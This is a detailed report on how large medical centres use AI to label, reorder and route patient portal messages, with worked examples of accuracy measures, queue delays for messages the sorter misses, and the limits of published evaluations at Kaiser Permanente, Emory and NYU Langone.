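# AI sorting of patient messages in large medical centres: how it is deployed, tested and overseen

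## What arrives in a physician's inbox and what sorting software does with it

Patients of large medical centres can write to their care team through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. A message may request a refill or a new appointment, or it may describe chest pain. A message sorter is software that reads each message as it arrives and gives it a label, a place in the queue or a destination. It is meant to reduce the time staff spend opening and forwarding messages and to keep urgent messages from waiting behind routine ones. Sorting can also cause harm, because a mislabelled message may sit unread or reach a clerk who is not trained to interpret it.

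Sorting software works inside the electronic health record, the system that holds charts, orders and test results. Epic, the largest American supplier of these systems, calls its patient portal MyChart and its clinician inbox In Basket. Besides patient messages, the inbox receives test results, notes from colleagues and automatic notices.

### From the patient's screen to an answer

Patients choose a message type before they write. Women's College Hospital in Ontario, which uses Epic, offers two types, according to *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use*. Scheduling requests are for appointments, and medical advice requests are for medical questions. The two can overlap, since someone who wants an earlier appointment because a wound has opened could reasonably pick either. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, medical advice requests make up about 8,000 of the roughly 16,500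 messages that reach the clinical teams each day, according to *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026). Snider is a nurse who directs patient care services for Emory's outpatient practices.

The message usually goes to a pool, an inbox from which any of several staff may pick it up. Every Emory department has one clinical pool and one administrative pool, and a simple rule assigns each message to a department based on the patient's last visit. A nurse or medical assistant opens the message, works out what it is about, and answers or forwards it. The physician receives the messages that other staff could not resolve. If a message mentions symptoms that need a closer look, Emory's policy is to telephone the patient. If nobody picks up, staff send a short reply asking the patient to call back or seek emergency care.

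In July 2025, before the software began routing any messages in two of Emory's neurology clinical pools, messages passed between staff an average of about 10 times in one pool and 8.7 times in the other.

For *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* (2024), Apathy, Hicks and colleagues interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health and watched them work through their inboxes. Administrative teams caused much of the friction. A scheduling clerk would pick up an appointment request, find no opening, and send it back to the physician to ask where the patient could fit. Medical assistants helped more, though a physician in *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* complained that assistants often lack the training to triage, so most messages reach the physician anyway. Some centres use nurses instead.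 UC Davis Health hired triage nurses who resolve many messages themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 5 health systems reined in patient portal messages*. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, Duke's endocrinology division had nurses intercept every message, which protected the physicians but moved the backlog to the nurses.

Clinicians mostly do not read urgent messages first, because they don't know which ones are urgent. Six of the 11 at MedStar told Apathy and colleagues that they did not rank messages themselves. They had to deal with every message eventually, and scanning the list first only added time, so they worked from top to bottom. Meanwhile, the patient may assume the doctor has seen the message. CommonSpirit Health's chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that a reply generally takes a day or two, and that the physician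 may be away or ill. Staff who triage messages may also judge some groups of patients differently from others.

Reorganising how staff handle messages can achieve a good deal before any AI is introduced. At Emory, the average time to complete a medical advice request fell from 6.55 days in December 2023 to 3.13 a year later and 2.54 in December 2025. Emory centralised its primary care messages in January 2024 and enforced electronic refill protocols by that July. AI-drafted replies went live only in September 2024, and the automatic routing pilot followed in 2025. About 85% of the improvement had come by December 2024, before routing began, so the dates don't support Snider's claim that AI drafts and routing account for the whole fall.

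### How many messages, and how much time

A *JAMA* study of Epic's pooled records from more than 2,000 American hospitals provides the best recent figures on volume. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that patient messages rose from 0.99 per active patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Only 30% of active patients sent a message in the first quarter of 2025. Patients who wrote sent 2.2 messages a year at the start of the study period and 5.4 at the end. Office visits rose 17% in the same years and telephone calls fell only 6%, so the messages added to existing work. AJMC also cites earlier research in which more than 30% of patients' messages were administrative, which is the main argument for routing some of them away from physicians.

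What a physician receives varies a lot by specialty. American oncologists received 151.6 inbox messages a week in 2022, of which patients initiated 13.4, according to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. A portal message sorter would handle less than a tenth of that inbox. To relieve its oncologists, a medical centre might do better to start with the automatic notices.

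Estimates of how long physicians spend on their inboxes vary widely. Arndt, Micek and colleagues studied academic primary care physicians from 2019 to 2023 and, according to the American Medical Association (AMA), found that inbox time rose by 14 minutes, or 24.4%, per eight hours of scheduled appointments. That implies a rise from about 57 minutes to 71. An earlier study that Arndt and colleagues cite found 25.1 minutes a day in primary care after the pandemic began, up from 21.7. Part of the gap arises because the first study measured time per eight scheduled hours and the second per day, and many physicians see patients for less than eight hours a day. The way time is logged may explain another part. Epic's timer stops after five seconds without activity, and a researcher in the AMA's *When it comes to inbox overload, U.S. physicians have it worst* thinks the logged time could be too low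 by a factor of two or three. Physicians' own estimates are much higher. The ten interviewed in *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* reported spending two to five hours a day on messages. A claim that sorting software saves time therefore means little unless time was measured the same way before and after the software was introduced.

### Four levels of authority

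Safety probably depends more on what a medical centre lets the sorting software do than on which model it runs on. In the most limited use, the software only shows staff a label. Duke's endocrinology nurses see a predicted category beside each message before they open it, and they still read every message themselves. DIHI reports that average turnaround fell from about three days to one, though in February 2026 the team was only beginning its formal evaluation. Even these labels can affect which patients wait, because the nurses can sort the list by predicted category and work through similar requests in batches.

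Some sorting software goes further and reorders the queue. Emory uses Epic's urgency model, which flags about 3% of medical advice requests as urgent. Every message stays in its pool and somebody will read it, but an urgent message that the software fails to flag waits behind the flagged ones. Ranking also requires a measure of urgency, which categories do not provide. Apathy and colleagues give the example of a "logistics" label, which would cover a request for an urgent appointment during a flare-up, a cancellation, and a note from a patient running ten minutes late.

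Routing goes further, because it changes who reads the message. Emory's software sends messages in administrative categories straight to the administrative pool. Snider reports that labels made a drastic difference to efficiency only when combined with routing, which gives centres an incentive to adopt it. Routing also makes errors more serious. A symptom buried in a scheduling request goes to administrative staff who may not recognise it, and the clinical team has no reason to look for it.

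At the highest level, the software's choice lets a message be settled without the physician, either by a nurse, pharmacist or clerk following a protocol or by an automatic reply. Staff settled messages under protocols long before AI, and at UC Davis this seems to have worked well, but now software picks which messages bypass the physician. If it picks wrongly and the staff member handling the message misses the problem, the next chance to catch it may be when the patient writes again.

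Suppliers also offer tools that draft replies, which is a separate function from sorting. Epic's drafting tool reads the message, looks up relevant parts of the record and writes a suggested answer for a clinician to edit, according to Washington University in St Louis (WashU). Drafting affects what the clinician sends and carries its own risk of errors in the text, but it does not change who receives the message or when. At Emory, though, sorting also affects drafting. Its version of Epic's categorisation has 16 categories, and since May 2025 the category has also selected the instructions for the draft. A question about changing a dose after a blood test gets both the medication and results labels, so the drafting tool receives both sets of instructions. A wrong label can therefore lead to a poor draft. Other tools work before the message is sent, such as the Vanderbilt Health assistant,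 which asks patients for missing details.

### How the software chooses a label

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 American studies and found several generations of sorters, from logistic regression to large language models. Two designs matter most to a buyer today.

Developers start with a language model such as BERT, which Google developed and trained on large quantities of unlabelled text, from which it learned how words affect one another's meaning. According to *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Current chatbots have far more. Developers then train the model further on patient messages that staff have already labelled. For each message, the training program compares the model's output with the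 staff's label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The finished model gives a new message one raw score per label, and a formula converts each score into a number between 0 and 1.

A medical centre has good reason to ask its supplier which formula converts the model's raw scores into final scores for each label. If every message must have exactly one label, developers normally use the softmax formula, e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels, where z_k is the raw score for label *k*. The results add up to 1. If a message may have several labels, they score each one separately as 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k)). For example, a refill request that also mentions dizziness might have raw scores of 2.0 for refill, 0.5 for scheduling and −1.0 for urgent. Softmax gives urgent a score of 0.04, while separate scoring gives it 0.27. These numbers are invented, and a model trained with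 one formula would arrive at different raw scores with the other, but the general problem is real. When labels compete, a high score for refill leaves little for urgent. With either formula, the sorter flags the message if the urgent score exceeds a threshold that people have set.

*Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages* describes an attempt to identify patients with COVID-19 from what they wrote. The researchers used 10,000 messages for training and validation and another 4,537 for testing. They compared three versions of BERT, one of them trained on hospital notes, and found very similar performance. They attributed this to patients writing in ordinary English, which looks nothing like a clinical note. A supplier's claim that its model has "clinical" training is therefore weak evidence that it will classify patients' messages better.

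The other design uses a general large language model, the type behind ChatGPT. Staff write instructions that list and define the categories. The software sends these instructions to the model with each message, and the model returns a category name. Duke built its sorter on large language models, and DIHI considers flexibility the sorter's main strength because the team can easily refine or add categories. A BERT sorter would need new labelled examples and retraining for each new category. Both designs need labelled messages for testing.

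A BERT sorter returns a score, so a committee can lower the threshold to catch more urgent messages or raise it to reduce false alarms. A large language model returns only a label by default. Developers can also ask it for a confidence figure, but somebody then has to check whether that figure matches how often the model is right. The underlying model may also change. Emory's drafting tool went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in under two years. Snider recounts that after the last upgrade, the drafts became wordy and tended to add unrequested advice about what to do if symptoms got worse, so staff had to write new instructions. An upgrade could also change how a sorter that depends on written instructions labels messages, and a changed label is harder to notice than a wordy draft.

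### Four measures of accuracy

To score an urgency sorter, clinicians first decide which messages in a test set are urgent. Suppose they read 1,000 messages and find 20 urgent ones, and the sorter flags 50 messages, including 15 of the 20.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the sorter flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages it leaves unflagged (945 of 980, or about 96%). Precision, which medical papers often call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct (15 of 50, or 30%). Prevalence is the share of all messages that are urgent (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%).

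Suppliers may also quote accuracy, the share of all messages that the sorter got right, which is 96% in this example. A sorter that never flagged anything would score 98% and miss every urgent message, so accuracy is close to useless when urgent messages are rare.

Precision depends heavily on the prevalence of urgent messages. If the same sorter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where 10% of messages are urgent, its precision rises from 30% to about 70%. This difference alone may prevent one department's results from applying to another. Emory's flag rate of 3% would produce around 240 flags a day at its current volume, but a flag rate alone is not enough to determine how many flags were right or how many urgent messages were missed.

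### How far adoption has gone

There is no known count of medical centres that sort messages with AI. The closest evidence is a 2025 national survey of US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the survey data for 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI and 42% used it to generate portal messages. Generating messages means drafting them, and sorting is not among the 16 uses the survey listed, so the 42% figure cannot be used to estimate how many hospitals sort messages with AI.

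The survey suggests that hospitals are likely to get sorting software from their record suppliers. Among hospitals that generated portal messages with AI, 77% relied solely on their record supplier, the highest share for any use on the list. Sorting also has to happen inside the inbox, so the pattern is probably similar.

Epic holds 43.7% of the American acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its customers can get the urgency model, categories and automatic routing that Emory uses. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 85% of its customers use Epic AI, but that figure covers everything from visit notes to billing. Oracle is another supplier, and the Oracle Cerner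 inbox that Apathy and colleagues observed at MedStar in 2023 had a "Priority Items" section, which most clinicians opened first. Staff could put messages there but patients could not, so a person still had to spot the urgent ones.

Suppliers are also changing what reaches the inbox. Community Health Network reported 73% fewer billing messages after it switched on Epic's assistant for patients, according to Fierce Healthcare. If easy questions disappear, clinical ones make up a larger share of the rest, and a sorter tested on the old mix may perform differently.

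Some centres build or buy their own sorting software. Duke built its sorter in-house, and it runs inside Epic. TechTarget's *Top ways to use AI in patient portal messaging* notes that researchers at Vanderbilt and NYU Langone have developed or tested their own urgency models. WakeMed in North Carolina brought in an outside company to streamline refill requests. Guo and colleagues found that most research on automated triage is still retrospective or consists of small pilots, so a centre that builds a sorter will have few results from live use to compare with its own. Building one may get easier in 2027, when Epic plans a wide release of a platform that lets hospitals assemble AI agents without writing code.

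## Moving urgent messages to the top of the queue

Two of the best-documented sorters in live use only change the order in which staff read messages. Every message still reaches the same staff.

Reordering messages is safer than routing them because mistakes do less harm. If the sorter wrongly flags a refill request as urgent, a nurse reads it a little early. If it misses an urgent message, someone trained to recognise the symptom still reads it, but later than they should. A routing sorter that made the same mistake could send a message about chest pain to a scheduling clerk. Reordering is also easy to undo. If the software fails, staff go back to reading messages in order of arrival, without having to retrieve any from another department.

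Software also saves the extra time that ranking messages takes, which was the main reason clinicians gave Apathy and colleagues for not doing it themselves. Shared pools don't save that time because, as Apathy and colleagues point out, somebody on the team still has to read each message and judge how urgent it is. A sorter makes a first judgement using almost no staff time, but a team that read 200 messages a day before will still read 200 afterwards.

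Some patients send urgent messages even when told not to. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its patients not to, yet *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication*, a 2018 study, found an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads. Many organisations had written procedures that assumed no messages would be urgent, and allowed staff 24 to 72 hours to deal with each one. The study suggested showing patients a notice about emergencies before they write, or employing enough staff to answer faster.

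### The Smart Messaging Tool in Southern California

The largest published evaluation comes from the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, the physicians' organisation that treats Kaiser Permanente's 4.9 million members in the region. (Kaiser Permanente's Northern California physicians run a separate programme. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes the work it grew out of.) Members used to pick a category for each message, and physicians received the messages in chronological order. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a message filed as a medication refill might mention chest pain further down. The portal carried a warning about emergencies, but patients did not always know that a symptom was serious.

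The group found no suitable product on the market, so its physicians built the Smart Messaging Tool. Since March 2023 it has read each message, given it a topic and moved high-acuity messages, those that suggest a serious medical problem, to the top of the inbox. The group's study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, compared the tool's first two years with the old system and covered more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. The tool classified 81% of messages correctly, while the categories patients had chosen were correct for 44%. The median time for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

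The accuracy figures show that patients' own categories were a poor guide, wrong more than half the time, but are much less informative about safety. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes the 44% as the accuracy of patients' reports of urgency, while Becker's describes a system in which patients chose a topic. Neither outlet explains who decided the correct labels, or whether that person could see the tool's answer first. If the 81% held for all 3 million messages, the tool mislabelled about 570,000. Most of those errors may have been harmless, such as a billing question labelled as scheduling, but an overall accuracy figure counts a missed heart attack the same way. A committee judging safety would need the tool's sensitivity for high-acuity messages.

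TechTarget quotes the developers as saying that they configured the models to tolerate more false alarms on high-acuity labels because missing a serious symptom is worse than reading a routine message early. This lowered the tool's scores on the usual measures, but it was a reasonable trade-off. A competing product with 85% accuracy could be more dangerous if it missed more serious symptoms.

#### Reading or replying

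Accounts of the study differ on which time fell from 22 hours to 5. Becker's calls the figures median response times, and TechTarget describes them as the time a provider takes to respond, although its headline refers to faster reading. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* describes them as the time clinicians took to receive and read a high-acuity message. The Federation represents the Permanente medical groups, and its account draws on Khang Nguyen, a physician and senior officer of both the Federation and the Southern California group. Its wording is the most specific of the three and the closest to the people who did the work. It also fits what the tool does, since reordering the inbox directly affects when a clinician opens a message and only indirectly affects when the patient hears back. The figures are best understood as time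 to reading, so they do not support promising patients a reply within five hours.

Five hours is also a long wait for some of the cases the tool is supposed to catch. Nguyen's example is a patient who writes that he feels weak and cannot move his arm. Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of a stroke's first symptoms. With a median of five hours, half of the high-acuity messages waited longer than that, and the symptoms had started before the patient wrote. Reordering the queue can bring forward care for a worsening infection or a bad reaction to a drug, but it cannot make the inbox a substitute for emergency care.

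#### What else changed

The medical group rolled out a Centralized Messaging Hub alongside the tool, staffed by clinicians who can handle many kinds of message. Extra readers would shorten the wait for high-acuity messages even if the software did nothing. TechTarget credits the hub and the tool together with helping the group manage record message volumes, but does not separate their effects. The Permanente Federation's *AI-powered patient portal enhances access, safety, and patient satisfaction* also describes a booking assistant that lets patients type what they need in their own words. The group launched it in October 2024, about 19 months after the tool went live. If patients used it instead of messaging their physician, fewer appointment requests would have reached the inbox during the last months of the study.

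The wait for ordinary messages would help to separate these effects. Reordering alone cannot shorten that wait, because every message that moves up pushes others down. If the median wait for ordinary messages also fell steeply, the hub or some other change caused much of the improvement. If it stayed level or rose while the wait for high-acuity messages fell, most of the improvement came from the tool. None of the three accounts gives this figure, so the high-acuity drop from 22 hours to 5 is evidence for the tool and the hub together, and a medical centre that buys only the software should expect a smaller drop.

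The comparison also depends on how messages were classified as high-acuity. If the tool's labels defined the group, the median for the later period leaves out every urgent message the tool missed, and the patients who sent those messages may have waited longer than before.

Asked about the tool's financial return, Nguyen told Becker's that "we haven't found one", and pointed instead to patients' quality of life and to strokes that quick action might prevent. The lack of a return is roughly what one would expect, since staff still have just as many messages to read. Becker's also reports that the tool made watching the inbox less mentally demanding and that physicians like catching problems in time, but neither effect is a financial return. The group is now developing automatic routing, which the Permanente Federation expects to free staff for other work. A medical centre that approves a tool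 that only reorders messages in the hope of saving money may come under pressure to let the software do more before the safety evidence justifies it.

### NYU Langone's nurse team

NYU Langone Health in New York had tested a similar idea earlier, which Yang and colleagues described in *JAMIA Open* in 2024. A team of registered nurses there handles a large share of the portal messages, which arrive day and night. The researchers trained a BERT model on more than 40,000 messages to recognise language describing serious problems, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. They then added a column to the nurses' inbox, headed "1st Msg Acuity", which marks messages the model classifies as high-acuity. Nurses can sort by this column and start with the marked messages. A small group of nurses tried it first, and the researchers adjusted the model in response to their comments before extending it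 to everyone.

For high-acuity messages that arrived outside office hours, the median time to reading fell from 66 minutes to 22. These figures clearly measure reading, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in staffing or message volume could account for part of the difference.

NYU Langone's nurses were faster before they had a sorter than Southern California's clinicians were with one. The gap probably has little to do with the models. NYU Langone's median of 66 minutes outside office hours means that somebody was already reading messages in the evenings and at weekends, and a sorter helps only if somebody is looking at the list. Before buying a sorter, a medical centre should find out how long its message pools go unread at night. If nobody opens them between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., even a perfect sorter will leave an evening message about chest pain unread for up to 14 hours.

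The median also does not show the longest waits. Before the change, staff read half of the messages within about an hour, but some sent outside office hours sat unread until the next working day. The median could have fallen to 22 minutes even if those waits got no shorter. A committee should therefore ask for the median, the time within which staff read 95% of high-acuity messages, and the longest wait.

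The column's heading suggests that the model scores the message that opens a conversation. If so, when a patient asks about a prescription and writes two days later that she is short of breath, the model might not flag the second message. This is another point to check with any supplier.

### Newer models and full rankings

The Southern California group has since tried a large language model on one department's messages. In *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, Dinh Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on 10,683 messages from 2,287 patients with blood cancers. The model works from written instructions and a few examples, and its label fills the "Topic" column of the clinician's inbox. They defined an urgent message as one describing symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours, a much looser standard than chest pain requires. Measured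 against clinicians' labels on a sample of the messages, the model had a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 84.5%.

These percentages appear to rest on very few messages. They fit a test set of 100 messages, 42 of them urgent, with one urgent message missed (41 of 42 is 97.62%) and nine false alarms among the other 58 (49 of 58 is 84.48%). The other scores in the abstract fit the same counts. With those counts, one more miss would have lowered sensitivity to 95.2%.

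Urgent messages make up far less than 42% of a real inbox. The abstract reports 433 urgent messages among the 10,683, or about 4%. At that rate, 1,000 messages would include 40 urgent ones, and the model would flag 39 of them along with about 149 that were not urgent. About one in five flagged messages would be urgent, and staff would read 188 flagged messages before they reached the unflagged ones. The study was retrospective, so it did not change the order in which staff read messages and could not measure whether any patient waited less.

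Other researchers question whether labels are the right basis for a queue. An urgent label splits the queue in two but doesn't order the messages within either part. If 15 messages are flagged urgent and a nurse opens them in order of arrival, she may read one about a spreading rash before one about a possible stroke. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduces a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, in which the model repeatedly picks the more urgent of two messages and its choices are combined into a full ranking. Comparing every pair in a queue of 20 takes 190 comparisons (20 × 19 / 2), though a good sorting method needs no more than about 70.

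If the model underrates an urgent message, a full ranking might delay it less than a flagging system would. The message could land in the middle of the queue, whereas without a flag it would wait behind every flagged message. The benchmark also addresses a weakness of earlier research, most of which dealt only with emergencies or with messages about a single disease or organ system, while a primary care pool receives messages of every kind. But a good result on a benchmark does not show that patients in a live clinic wait less.

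### How long a missed message waits

Reordering the queue makes some messages wait less and others wait longer, but the total waiting time stays the same. Suppose one nurse reads the messages, each takes 5 minutes, and an urgent message arrives with 19 others ahead of it. If the nurse reads them in order of arrival, the urgent message waits 19 × 5 = 95 minutes. If the sorter misses it and flags 15 messages that arrived later, those move ahead of it and it waits (19 + 15) × 5 = 170 minutes.

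The missed message waits those 75 extra minutes so that the flagged messages can wait less. If the 15 flagged messages arrived directly behind the missed one and none of the 19 ahead of it had a flag, they would have waited between 100 and 170 minutes in order of arrival. At the top of the queue they wait between 0 and 70 minutes, which saves 100 minutes each, or 1,500 in all. The 20 unflagged messages, including the missed one, each wait 75 minutes longer, which also adds up to 1,500 minutes.

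Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the flagged messages are truly urgent and how many urgent ones the sorter misses. A sorter with 75% sensitivity, like the one in the earlier example, moves three urgent messages forward for each one it misses. On these numbers, three patients each wait 100 minutes less and one waits 75 minutes longer. Most committees would probably accept that, but they should know that the fourth patient would have been better off without the sorter.

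A large pool could collect 500 messages over a weekend, which would produce 15 flags at Emory's flag rate of 3%. The missed message might then wait the full 170 minutes on Monday morning, in addition to its wait over the weekend.

During a normal working day the flags arrive gradually, and the added delay is usually smaller. If *n* messages are ahead of a missed message, each takes *t* minutes, and flagged messages take up a share *p* of the nurse's reading time, the missed message waits on average about *n* × *t* / (1 − *p*) minutes. Dividing by (1 − *p*) accounts for flagged messages that arrive while the missed message is waiting, including during the extra delay.

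| Share of reading time spent on flagged messages | Wait for a missed message with 19 ahead |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95 minutes |
| 3% | 98 minutes |
| 19% | 117 minutes |
| 44% | 170 minutes |

The 3% row matches Emory's flag rate and the 19% row matches the cancer model's at 4% prevalence, assuming that flagged messages take as long to read as others and the nurse is always busy. A single false alarm causes little delay, but many together lengthen the wait for every urgent message that the sorter misses. The delay also depends on the patients. Those in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of AI triage for messages from Medicaid patients, visited emergency departments at roughly four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid. A clinic with such patients should probably plan for more flags than a supplier's average.

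A modest delay can become dangerous if it runs past the end of the working day. If the missed message arrives at 2:30 p.m., a nurse reading in order of arrival opens it at 4:05. With 15 flagged messages ahead of it, she would reach it at 5:20. But if her shift ends at 5 and the next begins at 8 a.m., the patient waits until about 8:20, nearly 18 hours after writing, and longer if more messages are flagged overnight.

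#### Limiting the delay

A maximum wait keeps unflagged messages from falling behind indefinitely. Once a message has waited for a set time, say two hours, it moves to the top whatever its score. In the first example, the nurse would open the missed message after 120 minutes instead of 170. Becker's reports that every message in Southern California still gets an answer, but that does not limit how long a patient waits.

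The limit has to match the staff available. A nurse who spends 5 minutes on each message can read 24 in two hours. If 60 arrive in that time, most will reach the limit, and the queue will gradually return to order of arrival. The medical centre also has to decide whether a newly flagged message goes ahead of one that has reached its limit. Alternating between them is a reasonable rule, because neither kind can then block the other. The clock should keep running overnight, and a message that reaches its limit while the clinic is closed should alert someone on duty. Otherwise, a message sent on Friday evening would not count as late until Monday.

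The other remedy is to add a person to read the ordinary queue. While one nurse works through the flagged messages, this colleague reads the unflagged ones, starting with the oldest, and reaches the missed message after 95 minutes, however many flags come in. If a team instead divides two existing nurses between the queues, it will not read a missed message much sooner unless flags keep arriving.

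A second reader who only looks for danger signs can work much faster. At 30 seconds a message, she would reach the missed one in under ten minutes and could move it to the top. But at Emory's volume, skimming the unflagged medical advice requests would take about 65 hours of staff time every day. A centre that does not have the staff for this could have the second reader skim only messages that arrived overnight, or only those likely to remain unread at the end of a shift, since these face the longest waits.

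## Sending messages to other staff and settling them before the physician sees them

The sorter can send a message about a symptom to someone who never learned to recognise that symptom. The centre overlooks the problem only if the sorter sends the message to the wrong person and that person misses the symptom.

A committee can estimate how many urgent messages are sent to non-clinical staff and then overlooked. If *U* urgent messages arrive each day, the sorter sends a share *m* of them to non-clinical staff, and those staff recognise and pass on a share *r*, then the number overlooked is *U* × *m* × (1 − *r*). At a centre that receives 8,000 messages a day, of which 2% are urgent, *U* is 160. If the sorter misroutes 5% of these and staff catch three-quarters of the misrouted ones, eight go to non-clinical staff each day and two of those are overlooked. Halving either the sorter's error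 rate or the share that staff miss would reduce that to one a day, so centres have as much reason to test the receiving staff as the software.

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because the two errors tend to occur in the same messages. A message that opens with "chest pain" is easy for both the software and a clerk. If a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions in her last line that one calf has swollen, both may miss the swelling. A centre should measure *r* on messages that its sorter misrouted, since staff will do better on typical urgent ones.

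Staff also differ in how they handle messages. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* described one front-desk employee who screened messages for missing information and contacted patients to get it. Other front-desk staff did not feel comfortable replying and forwarded messages directly to the physician. Forwarding everything is safer, but it sends physicians the messages that routing was meant to spare them. Routing may also make staff less watchful, because a clerk who has received only scheduling requests for months has little reason to read each one to the end.

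### Desktop Medicine in Northern California

Kaiser Permanente's physicians in Northern California probably run the largest routing programme with published figures. According to *Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work*, patients' messages there used to go straight to physicians' inboxes. The group expected physicians to reply within two business days, and most departments encouraged them to have medical assistants help with certain types of message.

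In 2019 the group started Desktop Medicine, which puts a regional team of medical assistants, teleservice representatives, pharmacists and physicians between patients and their own physicians. A sorter labels each message as it arrives and directs it to one of these roles. Liu and colleagues report that developers trained the sorter on more than 20,000 messages labelled by nurses with triage experience. The sorter went live for adult and family medicine in May 2022 and for children's medicine that October.

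The sorter has 31 labels and can apply several to one message. Most name a topic, such as medications, skin conditions or knee pain, but some indicate how staff should handle the message. "Short done" marks messages that a teleservice representative can usually deal with quickly, and "language" marks those with non-English content. The developers added a label only once the team had a workflow for responding to it. Other centres could usefully copy this rule, because a label helps patients only if staff know how to act on it.

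Liu and colleagues analysed 4,709,261 messages from April to August 2023. The sorter gave at least one label to 77.6% of them and two or more to 29.2%. It labelled 359,144 messages (7.6%), or about 2,350 a day, "emergent", meaning that someone should review them quickly. More than a million messages received no label. Some of these must have been about topics that had no workflow yet, and the sorter may have failed to classify others, but Liu and colleagues do not separate the two. Unlabelled messages of either kind need to go to a staffed pool.

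Forty-one percent of the emergent messages (148,357) also had the medications label. A sorter limited to one label per message would have had to choose between the two. If messages can have several labels, the centre needs a rule for which label decides where a message goes, and a buyer should check that the emergent label always takes precedence.

#### Who settled the messages

Regional staff evaluated 4,835,200 messages during the study and settled 1,541,657 of them, or 31.9%, before they reached an individual physician's inbox. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* breaks this down by role. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from its percentages.

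| Outcome | Share of messages | Number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Settled by medical assistants or teleservice representatives | 21.4% | about 1,035,000 |
| Settled by regional physicians | 7.2% | about 348,000 |
| Settled by regional pharmacists | 3.3% | about 160,000 |
| Sent on to the patient's own physician | 68.1% | 3,293,543 |

More than a fifth of the settled messages therefore still took another physician's time. Staff other than physicians settled about a quarter of all messages, and some of that help was not new, because medical assistants were already helping with some messages before the programme began. A centre that expects a sorter to relieve its physicians of a third of their messages would be reading too much into the 31.9%.

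The study also had no comparison group, so its results don't show how much the sorter contributed and how much the team did. A regional team that opened every message without labels would have settled some of them too. The labels presumably make the work faster, because pharmacists can go straight to medication questions, but Liu and colleagues did not measure by how much. One of them, Jennifer Manickam, told Kaiser Permanente that "we certainly have not solved the problem" of message volume.

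#### What the study leaves out

In the main text of the paper, Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for any label. They do not report how many emergencies the sorter missed, how many of the 359,144 emergent labels were correct, or how many patients wrote again because the first answer had not helped. They conclude that early labelling can shorten the time to clinical assessment, but they publish no waiting times. The details of the sorter's training are in an online appendix, which a committee that wants to rely on the study should check for accuracy figures before asking the medical group. No later evaluation seems to have supplied the missing figures.

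The missing figures matter because staff settled so many messages. If medical assistants and teleservice representatives overlooked an urgent symptom in one of every 1,000 messages they settled, they would have missed about 1,035 such messages in five months, or nearly seven a day. Finding errors this rare takes a large audit. Even if clinicians read 3,000 randomly chosen settled messages and found no overlooked urgent symptoms, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

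The programme's design offers some protection. Liu and colleagues report that regional staff evaluated all 4.8 million messages, which suggests that a person decided whether each one could be settled. Pharmacists and physicians work in the same regional team, so a medical assistant who is unsure about a message should have someone to ask. A centre that routes messages to a clerk in a separate department may have neither safeguard.

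### The routing study at Emory

A much smaller study at Emory Healthcare, which compared routed and unrouted messages over the same two weeks, gives better evidence that routing speeds up answers. Harzand, Zia ul Haq and colleagues (2023) first reported it in a preprint (an article not yet peer reviewed), *Clinician-Trained Artificial Intelligence for Enhanced Routing of Patient Portal Messages*. Anderson and colleagues published the final version in *NEJM AI*.

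According to 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, researchers trained a language model on 40,000 messages that a clinician had labelled "urgent", "clinician", "refill", "schedule" or "form". The model then labelled and routed 469 conversations at four outpatient sites. The researchers compared these with 402 unrouted conversations from the same sites.

| Median per conversation | Unrouted | Routed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
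|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to first staff interaction | 1.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 1 hour (0.5 to 1.42) |
| Time to completion | 26.7 hours | 4.2 hours | 22.5 hours (17.7 to 36.3) |
| Staff interactions | 5 | 3 | 2 (1.4 to 2.9) |

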